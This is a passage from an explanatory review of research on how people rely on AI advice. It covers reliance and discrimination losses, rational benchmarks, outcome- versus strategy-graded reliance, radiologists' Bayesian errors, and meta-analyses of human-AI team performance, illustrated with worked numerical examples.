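With only 15 switches to make, she should make them all on sharp photographs. On average, she would get 13.5 of these right, plus 0.5 of the 5 sharp photographs on which she kept her own answer, plus 10 blurred ones. Adding these 24 correct answers to the other 58 gives 82.

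Her actual score, B, was 77. Her shortfall from the benchmark therefore has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ = (86 − 82)/6 = 4/6

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ = (82 − 77)/6 = 5/6.

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. For example, she might have switched on 10 sharp photographs and 5 blurred ones. Her two losses add up to 1.5, so she did worse than the AI alone, which would have a total of 1.

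The conditioned rates gave a different impression partly because they include the 8 shared mistakes, which don't affect her reliance level. The 4 cases in which she gave up a right answer do affect it, but they suggest that she followed the AI on the wrong occasions, which she can do even if she follows it too rarely overall.

### What the two losses measure

The next table adds the second person from the discussion of RAIR and RSR, who followed the AI in 22 of the 34 disagreements.

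| What the person does | Reliance level | Correct answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 70 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Switches as in the running example | 44% | 77 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Follows the AI on sharp photographs only | 59% | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches like the second person | 65% | 80 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80 | 1 | 0 |

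The second person over-relies on the AI, but almost all his loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. He follows it in only 2 more disagreements than he should, and each extra switch on a blurred photograph loses less than half a correct answer on average.

Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs because the level of reliance doesn't always affect the result. If two recommenders are both guessing, every level gives the same poor result, so it would be misleading to say that someone who followed the AI 90% of the time was far from the ideal.

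A discrimination loss of zero doesn't prove good judgement, though. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss because following it every time leaves no cases to choose between. Her sensitivity (d′) would be undefined without a correction.

Reliance loss can also overstate what the person in the running example would gain by changing only how often she follows the AI, because it is calculated as if she could tell sharp photographs from blurred ones perfectly and acted on that distinction. If she followed the AI in 5 more disagreements, chosen at random from the 19 in which she had kept her answer, she would gain less than one correct answer on average, not four. To gain all four, she would first have to learn which cases to follow it on.

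### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three experiments from 2019 to 2021. The experiments used AI systems that predate today's chatbots, so the results are better evidence about the method than about how people use current AI.

In 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants performed better and accepted more advice when the AI gave them more information. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that the AI alone did better than participants in every condition, and better than a rational decision-maker who relied on the AI as often as participants did. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score, because participants' own answers added little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

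In that experiment, the group shown the AI's accuracy and the group shown a heatmap of influential words had similar reliance losses, but the accuracy group had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when the AI was the better judge. This is a little puzzling because the accuracy figure was the same for every review.

The second reanalysis concerns the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and an AI achieved complementary performance in every condition. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed only the questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They confirmed that participants beat the baseline, but found that participants achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

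Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, as the second person in the table did. Explanations made no significant difference to either loss. If this is right, merely persuading participants to follow the AI less often would have improved their scores very little.

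Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton ran the third experiment in 2021. Participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the concurrent and sequential protocols. In the reanalysis, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore have led people to follow the AI at a more appropriate rate without helping them choose when to follow it.

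Guo and colleagues also conclude from participants' much higher scores that they did better when giving probabilities than when giving yes-or-no predictions, but the payoff rule favours probabilities. It gives 1 minus the squared error, so someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.75, while someone who tosses a coin for each yes-or-no prediction averages 0.5. Better evidence for their conclusion is that participants with the AI's help outscored unaided people on probabilities but only matched them on yes-or-no predictions.

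### What counts as available information?

A rational benchmark depends on what the analyst assumes the decision-maker could have known. Here are three analyses of the same 100 cases:

| What the analyst counts as visible | Benchmark | Rational reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the two answers | 80 | 100% | undefined | undefined |
| Also whether the photograph is sharp | 86 | 59% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
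| Every detail of each photograph | 92 | 65% | 0.58 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the analyst treats every photograph as unique. The data contain only one outcome for each photograph, so the "rational" decision-maker in effect already knows the answer. This is overfitting, because the rule fits chance patterns in one dataset and wouldn't work on new cases. Guo and colleagues use this calculation as an upper bound on the benchmark.

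For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. They form the groups using one part of the data and test the choices on the rest. With too few groups, the decision-maker ignores useful information, and with too many, the choices fail on new cases. Their main results use the upper bound, which exaggerates how well anyone could have done, but they report that the same conclusions hold with the lower bound.

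Even with only two groups, a small sample can mislead the analyst. Suppose the AI is right in half of all disagreements over blurred photographs. In a sample of 14 such disagreements, it would still be right in 4 or fewer about 9% of the time, and the analyst would then wrongly conclude that the person should always trust herself on blurred photographs.

The opposite problem arises when the person knows something the analyst doesn't. If the analyst records only the two answers, a rational decision-maker who follows the AI in 15 of the 34 disagreements has to choose them at random and gets 74.4 correct answers on average. The person got 77. Her discrimination loss would be negative, which is impossible if the benchmark includes everything she knew. (It can also happen by luck.)

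Guo and colleagues partly deal with this by including the person's first answer in the information, since it reflects what she knows. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure she was. A doctor may be certain of her diagnosis because the patient looks unusually pale, or she may be guessing, but the recorded answer is "ill" either way. Asking for her confidence along with her first answer would help.

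The framework also allows only a choice between the two recommendations, so someone who corrected all 8 shared mistakes in the running example could score well above the "benchmark". It doesn't cover numerical estimates, because people can settle on a value between their own estimate and the AI's.

### Did participants know enough to do well?

A participant can fall short of a benchmark without reasoning badly. The rational decision-maker in the running example knows that the AI is right in 18 of 20 disagreements over sharp photographs. If the participant wasn't told this and couldn't learn it from feedback, it would be unfair to call her choices irrational.

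In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. Participants need to know the possible outcomes, the choices open to them, how the researchers will score their decisions, and enough about how the AI's advice relates to the truth.

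In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. In a simplified version without the original's confidence scores, suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. Its warnings are right 80% of the time if half of all flights are delayed, but only about 31% of the time if a tenth are. A participant who doesn't know how often flights are delayed therefore can't tell whether to follow a warning.

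Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 and could analyse the tasks in 39 of them in this way. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Another 25 did not, and the remaining 4 didn't report enough detail to tell. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged participants by a different scoring rule from the one used to pay them.

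When participants do have enough information, researchers can look for the cause of a poor result. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss:

- Prior loss: she starts with wrong beliefs, for instance about how often the AI errs.
- Receiver loss: she misreads or overlooks part of what she sees.
- Updating loss: she doesn't change her beliefs by the right amount.
- Optimisation loss: she makes a poor choice given what she believes.

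Someone may also misunderstand the task, which could look like any of the four. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Telling the person in the running example how accurate the AI is would not help her if her problem were that she had overlooked the blur.

One could object that real decisions rarely come with such complete instructions, and that a doctor should be able to draw on her own experience. Hullman and colleagues reply that a study that relies on participants' experience also tests whether their prior beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. One way to account for prior knowledge is to record participants' first answers, as in the framework above. Their argument still allows comparisons between groups. If a randomised experiment finds that people get more answers right with an AI, the AI helped, even if we can't say whether the unaided group reasoned badly.

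### The cost of checking

The benchmark of 86 treats thinking as free. But as Moray and Inagaki argued about complacency, checking is worthwhile only up to a point.

In the running example, the best rule gets 6 more correct answers than copying the AI. If a person puts the same effort into deciding between her own answer and the AI's in each of the 34 disagreements, that effort is worthwhile only if its burden each time is less than 6/34, or about 18%, of the value of a correct answer. But someone who copies the AI from the start also avoids forming her own first answers. Getting the 6 extra correct answers would then require work on all 100 cases, which is worthwhile only if the burden per case is less than 6% of the value of a correct answer. Above that, it is rational to rely on the AI every time and accept 20 mistakes.

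Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies.

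In the first study, participants without explanations accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Other participants saw the AI's suggested path highlighted as an explanation, and the path went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the hardest ones (50 squares by 50), where solving the maze alone took much more work than following the path. In later studies, people over-relied less when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. The last study estimated how much people valued explanations, and the value was higher when mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to read.

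Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, not just a fixed weakness in human thinking. This would also explain why many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations, since checking an explanation was often about as much work as doing the task. The paper's own experiments show that behaviour moved in the direction the theory predicts, but not that participants balanced effort against accuracy correctly. Real explanations are also rarely so easy to check, because an AI can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer without a visible error such as a path that crosses a wall.

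Checking may also benefit someone other than the person who does it. In most of these studies, participants earned $4 regardless of how many mazes they got right, so someone who cared only about money had no reason to check anything. A clerk who approves an AI's decisions on benefit claims without reading them may be making the best choice for herself, while claimants are harmed by the errors she misses. An analyst who includes the time and effort of checking in the benchmark therefore has to decide whose gains and losses to count.

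### How much can an AI add to what a person knows?

An AI is most useful to someone when it knows things that she doesn't. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure this with the same kind of benchmark. If D is a person's decisions and V is some further information, then

complementary value of V = R(D and V) − R(D),

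where R is the best expected score that a rational decision-maker could achieve with the information in brackets. In the running example, the person's answers alone allow a score of 70. Adding the AI's answers raises this to 80, so they are worth 10, and knowing which photographs are sharp is then worth another 6.

To test the idea, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They built two AIs with almost the same accuracy. One used two features that participants could see but not understand, because the researchers had renamed them "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so this AI could add more to what participants knew. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw how much each feature had affected the estimate, and some also saw highlights on the features that gave the AI most of its extra information.

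The AI with more information to add reduced participants' errors by 6.24 percentage points on average, against 5.96 for the other AI. Participants seem to have benefited from the extra information only when the display highlighted it. With highlights, the reductions were 6.94 points for the more informative AI and 5.31 for the other. Without highlights, they averaged about 5.9 and 6.3 points respectively, if the groups were about equal in size.

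The researchers also reanalysed data from 5,524 people who had judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information in the analysis, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so they missed much of the value of the AI's predictions. These percentages depend on the seven features the researchers used to describe the videos, such as blur or a flickering face, and viewers may notice other things.

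### Can informative advice make decisions worse?

Extra information can't harm a rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it. If advice makes someone's decisions worse on average, she must be using it badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express this as

actual benefit = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty.

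The marginal value is what the AI could add to the person's own knowledge, and the penalty is what she loses by using it imperfectly. In the running example, the marginal value is 16 correct answers, the difference between the benchmark of 86 and her unaided score of 70. Her actual score is 77, so the penalty is 9, with 4 from reliance loss and 5 from discrimination loss. The benefit is therefore 16 − 9 = 7 correct answers. If the penalty had been more than 16, she would have done better without the AI.

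Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such penalties among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. The study first appeared in 2023 and used an AI from a 2019 paper, so it doesn't show what radiologists would do with a current system.

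The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, whereas the clinical history did. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when those predictions were confident and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain. The predictions also made uncertain radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

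To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the changes in the radiologists' estimates with the changes Bayes' theorem would require. In the model that fitted best, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient is ill. A shadow on the X-ray raises her estimate to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI, working from the same X-ray, also reports 75%. If the AI found separate evidence, the odds would be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. If it only detected the same shadow, her estimate should stay at 75%. A doctor who ignores the overlap and treats patients above 80% would wrongly treat this one. Giving the AI's report half the weight that separate evidence would deserve brings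 the odds down to 3 × √3, about 5.2 to 1, or 84%, which is still too high.

Counting the same evidence twice can make radiologists worse, but automation neglect alone could not, because they would still move in the right direction, only not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists with the AI's help.

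Amin and colleagues work out in theory when double counting does most harm. When a person and an AI share little information, even someone who ignores the overlap gains from the AI's help. When they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. When they share nearly everything, the better of the two working alone always does better than the person with the AI's help. In every case, a sufficiently accurate AI does better by itself than as an assistant, unless people also get better at using it. These results assume that people ignore the overlap completely, and someone who allows for part of it would lose less.

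### When nobody knows how the AI makes its errors

A Bayesian benchmark requires knowing how likely the AI is to give each recommendation when the truth is one thing or another. Most users of AI don't know this. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that there is then no single correct Bayesian response without further assumptions. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way in which the AI's recommendations arise.)

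In their experiment, 377 people in the United States looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person pictured was over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. The researchers collected 60,252 pairs of estimates.

Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong belief, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong belief. A simple Bayesian calculation predicts a different pattern. If the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups and uses independent evidence, an AI answer of "over 21" should raise an estimate from 50% to 80%, but from 5% to only about 17%. Two non-Bayesian models predicted participants' average behaviour better than the model that Agarwal and colleagues had used for radiologists.

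Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation to people over and under 21. The same pattern appeared in both groups, so a lack of information about accuracy doesn't explain it. But even the informed group didn't know how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. A Bayesian model that allows for any kind of overlap can fit almost any change from an intermediate estimate. It can't explain why people who had reported 0% or 100% changed their minds, because no evidence can shift a Bayesian's belief once it is certain. Some of these people may have meant only that they were very sure.

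## Should reliance be judged by each decision or by overall results?

A rational benchmark describes the best average result over many decisions, but people who worry about reliance on AI usually have single decisions in mind, such as a doctor accepting an AI's wrong diagnosis. Researchers disagree about which to use when judging reliance.

Fok and Weld describe two ways to judge a single decision. Outcome-graded reliance, the common definition, depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if a person accepts advice when the AI is expected to do better than she would and rejects it otherwise, regardless of whether the advice turns out to be right.

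Other researchers judge the whole pattern of decisions by how well the person and the automation perform together. According to Schemmer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2008) thought that if automation is right 99% of the time and a person is right 50% of the time, it is appropriate for the person to rely on the automation every time. Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, follows them and defines appropriate reliance as the pattern of behaviour most likely to give the best joint performance.

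The standards therefore differ in what they apply to, and in whether they use actual or expected results:

| | Actual results | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| **Each decision** | Outcome-graded: was the AI right this time? | Strategy-graded: was the AI expected to do better than the person? |
| **Overall results** | Schemmer and colleagues: did the team beat both the person and the AI? | Talone: was this pattern the most likely to give the best result? |

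Raees and Papangelis say the common definition assesses people's overall behaviour, while Schemmer and colleagues say it works case by case. Both descriptions make sense, because researchers grade each decision separately and then report the totals as rates.

### The case against judging by outcomes

Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply the outcome-graded standard until the result is known. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world and gets a bad result through bad luck wasn't wrong to see that doctor.

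They also object that the standard can lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. A bank clerk receives two loan applications with the same details, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. She accepts both predictions, but only one borrower repays. By the outcome-graded standard, she relied appropriately on the AI for the borrower who repaid and over-relied on it for the other, although she had no way to tell them apart.

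More cases don't solve the problem. Suppose the clerk receives 100 identical applications, the AI predicts repayment every time, and 90 borrowers repay. If she accepts every prediction, she accepts all 10 wrong ones, so her over-reliance rate is 100% and her under-reliance rate is 0%. If she rejects them all, the two rates swap. If she accepts a random half, both rates average 50%. Whatever she does, the two rates add up to 100% on average, so she can lower one only by raising the other. But if both errors are equally bad, accepting every prediction is the best policy, because 90 of the 100 predictions are right.

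Fok and Weld give a more extreme example, in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should follow the AI. Over 100,000 yes-or-no questions, she would make about 40,000 mistakes alone and the AI would make about one. If they err independently, the AI is wrong in only about one in 67,000 of their disagreements, so her disagreement is almost no evidence against it. But if she always follows the AI, she accepts its one mistake, and her over-reliance rate is 100%.

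These examples show that judging reliance by outcomes can be unfair to individuals, but it is still useful for comparing groups. If researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a program and give everyone the same cases, both groups face the same unlucky outcomes. A large enough difference between the groups' error rates then reflects a difference in behaviour, even if some of the errors were unavoidable.

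### How often do the two verdicts differ?

In the running example, the person and the AI disagreed on 20 sharp photographs, where the AI was usually right, and 14 blurred ones, where it was usually wrong. Suppose she switched to the AI's answer on 10 sharp photographs and 5 blurred ones, with these results:

| What she did | Cases | AI right | AI wrong | Strategy-graded verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
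| Sharp photograph, switched | 10 | 9 | 1 | appropriate |
| Sharp photograph, kept her answer | 10 | 9 | 1 | under-reliance |
| Blurred photograph, switched | 5 | 2 | 3 | over-reliance |
| Blurred photograph, kept her answer | 9 | 2 | 7 | appropriate |

She relied appropriately in 19 of the 34 cases by each standard, but the two sets of 19 differ. In 3 cases she made a bad choice that turned out well, for example when she kept her own answer on a sharp photograph that the AI happened to get wrong. In another 3, her choice was good but she was unlucky. The two standards give the same result for the other 28.

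Someone who always followed the AI on sharp photographs and her own judgment on blurred ones would score perfectly under the strategy-graded standard. The outcome-graded standard would count 2 of the disagreements as over-reliance and 4 as under-reliance.

### Avery and Blake

Even perfect reliance doesn't guarantee good results. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. They get advice from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see at once whether it is right. Both accept its answer when it is right and otherwise work the answer out themselves. Their expected scores are

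Avery: 10% + 80% of the remaining 90% = 82%

Blake: 10% + 50% of the remaining 90% = 55%.

Both accept all the correct advice and reject all the incorrect advice, so their reliance is faultless when graded by outcome. In 45 of 100 cases, Blake rejects the AI's wrong answer but chooses another wrong one, which still counts as appropriate reliance.

Fok and Weld conclude that overall performance is a better goal for designers than outcome-graded reliance. But the example doesn't favour strategy-graded reliance, because Avery and Blake are faultless by that standard too. Both also achieve complementary performance, and Blake gains more from the AI, 5 percentage points against Avery's 2. Their final scores differ because one of them is better at classifying images without help, which has nothing to do with reliance.

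### What should the expectation rest on?

To apply the strategy-graded standard, a researcher must decide which information to use in judging whether the person or the AI was expected to do better. Fok and Weld discuss several possibilities.

One basis for deciding when to rely on an AI is its past performance. By that standard, the person in the running example should follow the AI whenever they disagree, which rules out complementary performance.

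Whether reliance is appropriate may also depend on the details of the case. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. The person in the running example could likewise override the AI on blurred photographs and score 86.

The recommendation itself can also indicate how likely the AI is to be right. For example, an AI might report a tumour on 20 of 100 scans and be right about 19, and report no tumour on the other 80 and be right about 61. It would be 80% accurate overall, but its positive reports would be much more reliable than its negative ones. If all errors are equally bad, a doctor should generally accept the positive reports, and should use her own judgement on the other scans if she is right about more than 76% of them.

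Finally, the person may have an explanation, though Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely improve her choices unless they help her verify the answer.

Whether a person's reliance is judged appropriate can depend on which information is considered. In the running example, the person sometimes kept her own answer on a blurred photograph. She under-relied on the AI each time if only past performance is considered, but her reliance was appropriate if the blur is considered too.

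It also matters whose expectation the researcher uses. If a person wrongly believes she is right 90% of the time, keeping all her answers makes sense to her. Fok and Weld note that the team's performance may drop when people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's, which suggests they mean the person's own expectation. But by that standard, nobody could under-rely through overconfidence, one of the main failures researchers want to detect. Using the true accuracies would be unfair to people who didn't know them, so the test should be what the person could have worked out from the information she had, as Hullman and colleagues argue.

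The more a person can find out about a particular answer, the closer the strategy-graded standard comes to the outcome-graded one. If she can easily check the answer completely, accepting a wrong one is a mistake under both standards. Fok and Weld examined 29 tasks from earlier studies and judged that explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer in only 5 of them. They found that all 5 showed complementary performance, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they presumably knew the results when they sorted the tasks. Still, if their classification is roughly right, people in outcome-graded studies could seldom have checked the advice they were marked wrong for accepting.

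### The case for judging single decisions

One argument for judging decisions separately is that people can recognise some of an AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues, following Talone, distinguish systematic errors, which people can identify, from random errors, which have no recognisable pattern. They argue that when all of an AI's errors are random, people should always follow it if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse. When some errors are systematic, people should evaluate each case individually.

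The rule for random errors is too simple, because people may know when they are right. Suppose an AI errs at random in 20% of cases and a person is right in 70 cases out of 100. She is certain of her answer in 50 of those 70 cases, and never certain when she is wrong. If she keeps her answer in those 50 and follows the AI in the rest, she gets about 50 + 40 = 90 right, even though she can't recognise any of the AI's errors. So deciding case by case can improve results if either the AI's errors or the person's own follow a pattern she can recognise.

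Even when a system's errors follow a pattern, people who don't know the pattern can make little use of it. In Talone's experiment, participants guarded the edge of a search area in virtual reality while a robot looked for objects inside it. The robot's reliability was 90% in some environments and 10% in others. Compared with participants who received minimal information about the robot's reliability, those who received full information, including what affected it, relied on the robot more when it performed well and less when it performed poorly. Making the consequences of missed objects more serious did not change how appropriately participants relied on the robot.

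Someone who uses no judgement can also pass a test of overall results. In the running example, a person who copies the AI without looking at the photographs scores 80, three more than the person who considers each case. Fok and Weld think it is arguably naive to call it meaningful oversight when people have merely come to trust an AI blindly. The same complaint applies to strategy-graded reliance if the expectation rests only on past performance.

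Someone who copies the AI also has no protection if it gets worse. If an update cuts the AI's accuracy from 80% to 60% and nobody notices, the copier's score falls from 80 to 60. If the other person's errors are independent of the AI's and she keeps switching at the same rates, her score falls only from 77 to about 70.

Some people have a duty to check each output, however good the AI is on average. Williams describes a model rule that New York judges may adopt. It requires anyone who files a document written with AI to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. Their signature certifies that they have done so, and the court may sanction them if they haven't. A lawyer who files an invented case can hardly defend herself by pointing out that her other citations were real.

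A lawyer who signs a document without reading it has broken the duty to review it even if every citation is real, so the lawyer's reliance isn't judged purely by results. The American Bar Association's guidance does let lawyers check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. A tool's overall record can therefore affect how much care each document needs, but the lawyer still has a duty to review each one.

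### What do the overall results show?

People usually do better with an AI than alone, but the two together often do worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and both together. People with an AI outperformed people without one by a Hedges' g of 0.64 (roughly 0.64 standard deviations), enough to lift an average person to about the 74th percentile of unaided people.

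The comparison with the better of the two alone was less encouraging. A negative figure in this table means that the combination did worse:

| Experiments | Combination minus the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
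| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

Reliance was therefore not appropriate on average by Schemmer and colleagues' definition. Vaccaro and colleagues mention both over-reliance and under-reliance as possible reasons for the losses. But people made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Someone who makes the final decision can't do worse than the AI just by accepting wrong advice, because the AI makes the same mistakes. So when the AI was better than the person alone, people overruled it too often or in the wrong cases.

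Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A rough calculation supports the suggestion. It assumes that people and the AI err independently, and that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. Exactly one of the two is then right in about 48% of the hotel cases and 36% of the bird cases. To reach the scores in the table, participants must have ended with the right answer in about 60% of those hotel cases and 86% of those bird cases. Always following the AI would have got 69% of those hotel cases right, so participants did worse than that simple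 rule. Always keeping their own answers would have got 61% of those bird cases right, so participants did much better than that rule. But two tasks are too few to show that the suggestion holds in general.

The results also depend on whether people had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback, and most of those reported only average performance over all trials. An average of 77% could mean that someone scored 77% throughout or improved from 67% to 87%.

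Human-AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the human or AI alone with feedback (+0.12) and slightly worse without it (−0.17), though neither figure clearly differed from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Berger, Burton and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is.

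This fits the idea that people need evidence about themselves and the AI before they can choose a good strategy. However, the +0.30 is based on only 24 results, and its 95% interval is −0.18 to +0.48, so the true value could easily be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways, but the direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other study features one at a time.

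Most of these experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. As in the older experiments, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18), across 1,955 results from 420 papers.

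That second figure comes from only 171 results, about 9% of the total, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. If researchers mainly test the AI alone when they expect it to do well, those experiments may not be typical. The automated method could also miss studies or extract the wrong numbers, and only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that dividing the work could improve results even if people don't get better at judging the AI's advice.

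### What do averages hide?

An average of right and wrong answers doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. According to the 2024 meta-analysis, a rare error in radiology or bail decisions can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent such errors, even if the AI is more accurate overall.

In the running example, the person makes 23 mistakes and someone who copies the AI makes 20. Suppose 2 of the AI's mistakes are serious, and the person catches both and makes no serious mistakes of her own. If an ordinary mistake counts as 1 and a serious one as k, her total is 23 and the copier's is 18 + 2k. She therefore does better whenever a serious mistake is more than 2.5 times as bad as an ordinary one.

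Mistakes of the same kind can also have different stakes. A bank clerk who correctly assesses 95 loans of £1,000 each and wrongly approves 5 of £100,000 each is right 95% of the time, but has put £500,000 at risk. She would do better to follow the AI on small loans and check the large ones herself, even if this made her slightly less accurate overall.

An AI's errors may fall mainly on one group of people. The table shows how this could happen in 100 cases, 90 from a large group and 10 from a small one:

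| | Large group | Small group | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70 |
| AI alone | 76 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 80 |
| AI for the large group, person for the small one | 76 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 83 |

Copying the AI raises the total from 70 to 80, but people in the small group get worse service than before. Over-reliance rates wouldn't reveal this either unless the researcher calculated them separately for each group.

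Pooling many studies hides further differences in what they measure. *AutoAnalysis* puts gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on the same scale, but acknowledges that this doesn't make them equivalent in practice. For example, evidence that AI speeds up essay writing doesn't show that it will improve a hospital's diagnoses.

### When do the standards agree, and what is each one for?

The best overall pattern of reliance often consists of the best choice in each case. If all decisions are equally important, nobody's time is limited, and both standards use the same information, strategy-graded reliance and Talone's definition require the same behaviour.

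Judging each decision and judging overall results can lead to different conclusions when a person doesn't have time to examine every decision closely. A doctor with an hour to read 60 scans may do best overall if she accepts the AI's reading of 50 and spends her time on the 10 most doubtful ones, even though a closer look at any one of the 50 might have improved that decision.

A participant can also follow a good strategy and still get a poor team result, especially in a small study. Suppose she sees 16 photographs and applies the best rule from the running example. If she and the AI disagree on two blurred photographs, her final answers differ from the AI's only on those two. She has a 51% chance of beating the AI, a 41% chance of equalling it and an 8% chance of doing worse. She would therefore fail a test of complementary performance about half the time, even though nobody with the same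 information could have chosen better.

A hospital deciding whether to introduce an AI should look at overall results, weighted by how serious each error is and broken down by patient group. The comparison should include the AI working alone. For training a doctor or judging her conduct, the strategy-graded standard is fairer, with the expectation based on what she could have known. Outcome-graded counts are useful for finding cases where advice did harm and for comparing two designs on the same cases.

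Using outcome-graded counts to assign blame could make decisions worse. If the hospital disciplined doctors for accepting wrong advice but never noticed when they rejected correct advice, doctors would have a reason to ignore the AI. If the person in the running example ignored it, she would never be misled by it, but she would get 70 cases right instead of 77.

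## Does a well-calibrated model produce well-calibrated trust?

Many AI systems show a confidence percentage with each answer. A model has good confidence calibration if these percentages match its results, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This is a property of the model, while calibration of trust is a property of the person using it. Experiments show that a well-calibrated model often doesn't produce well-calibrated trust.

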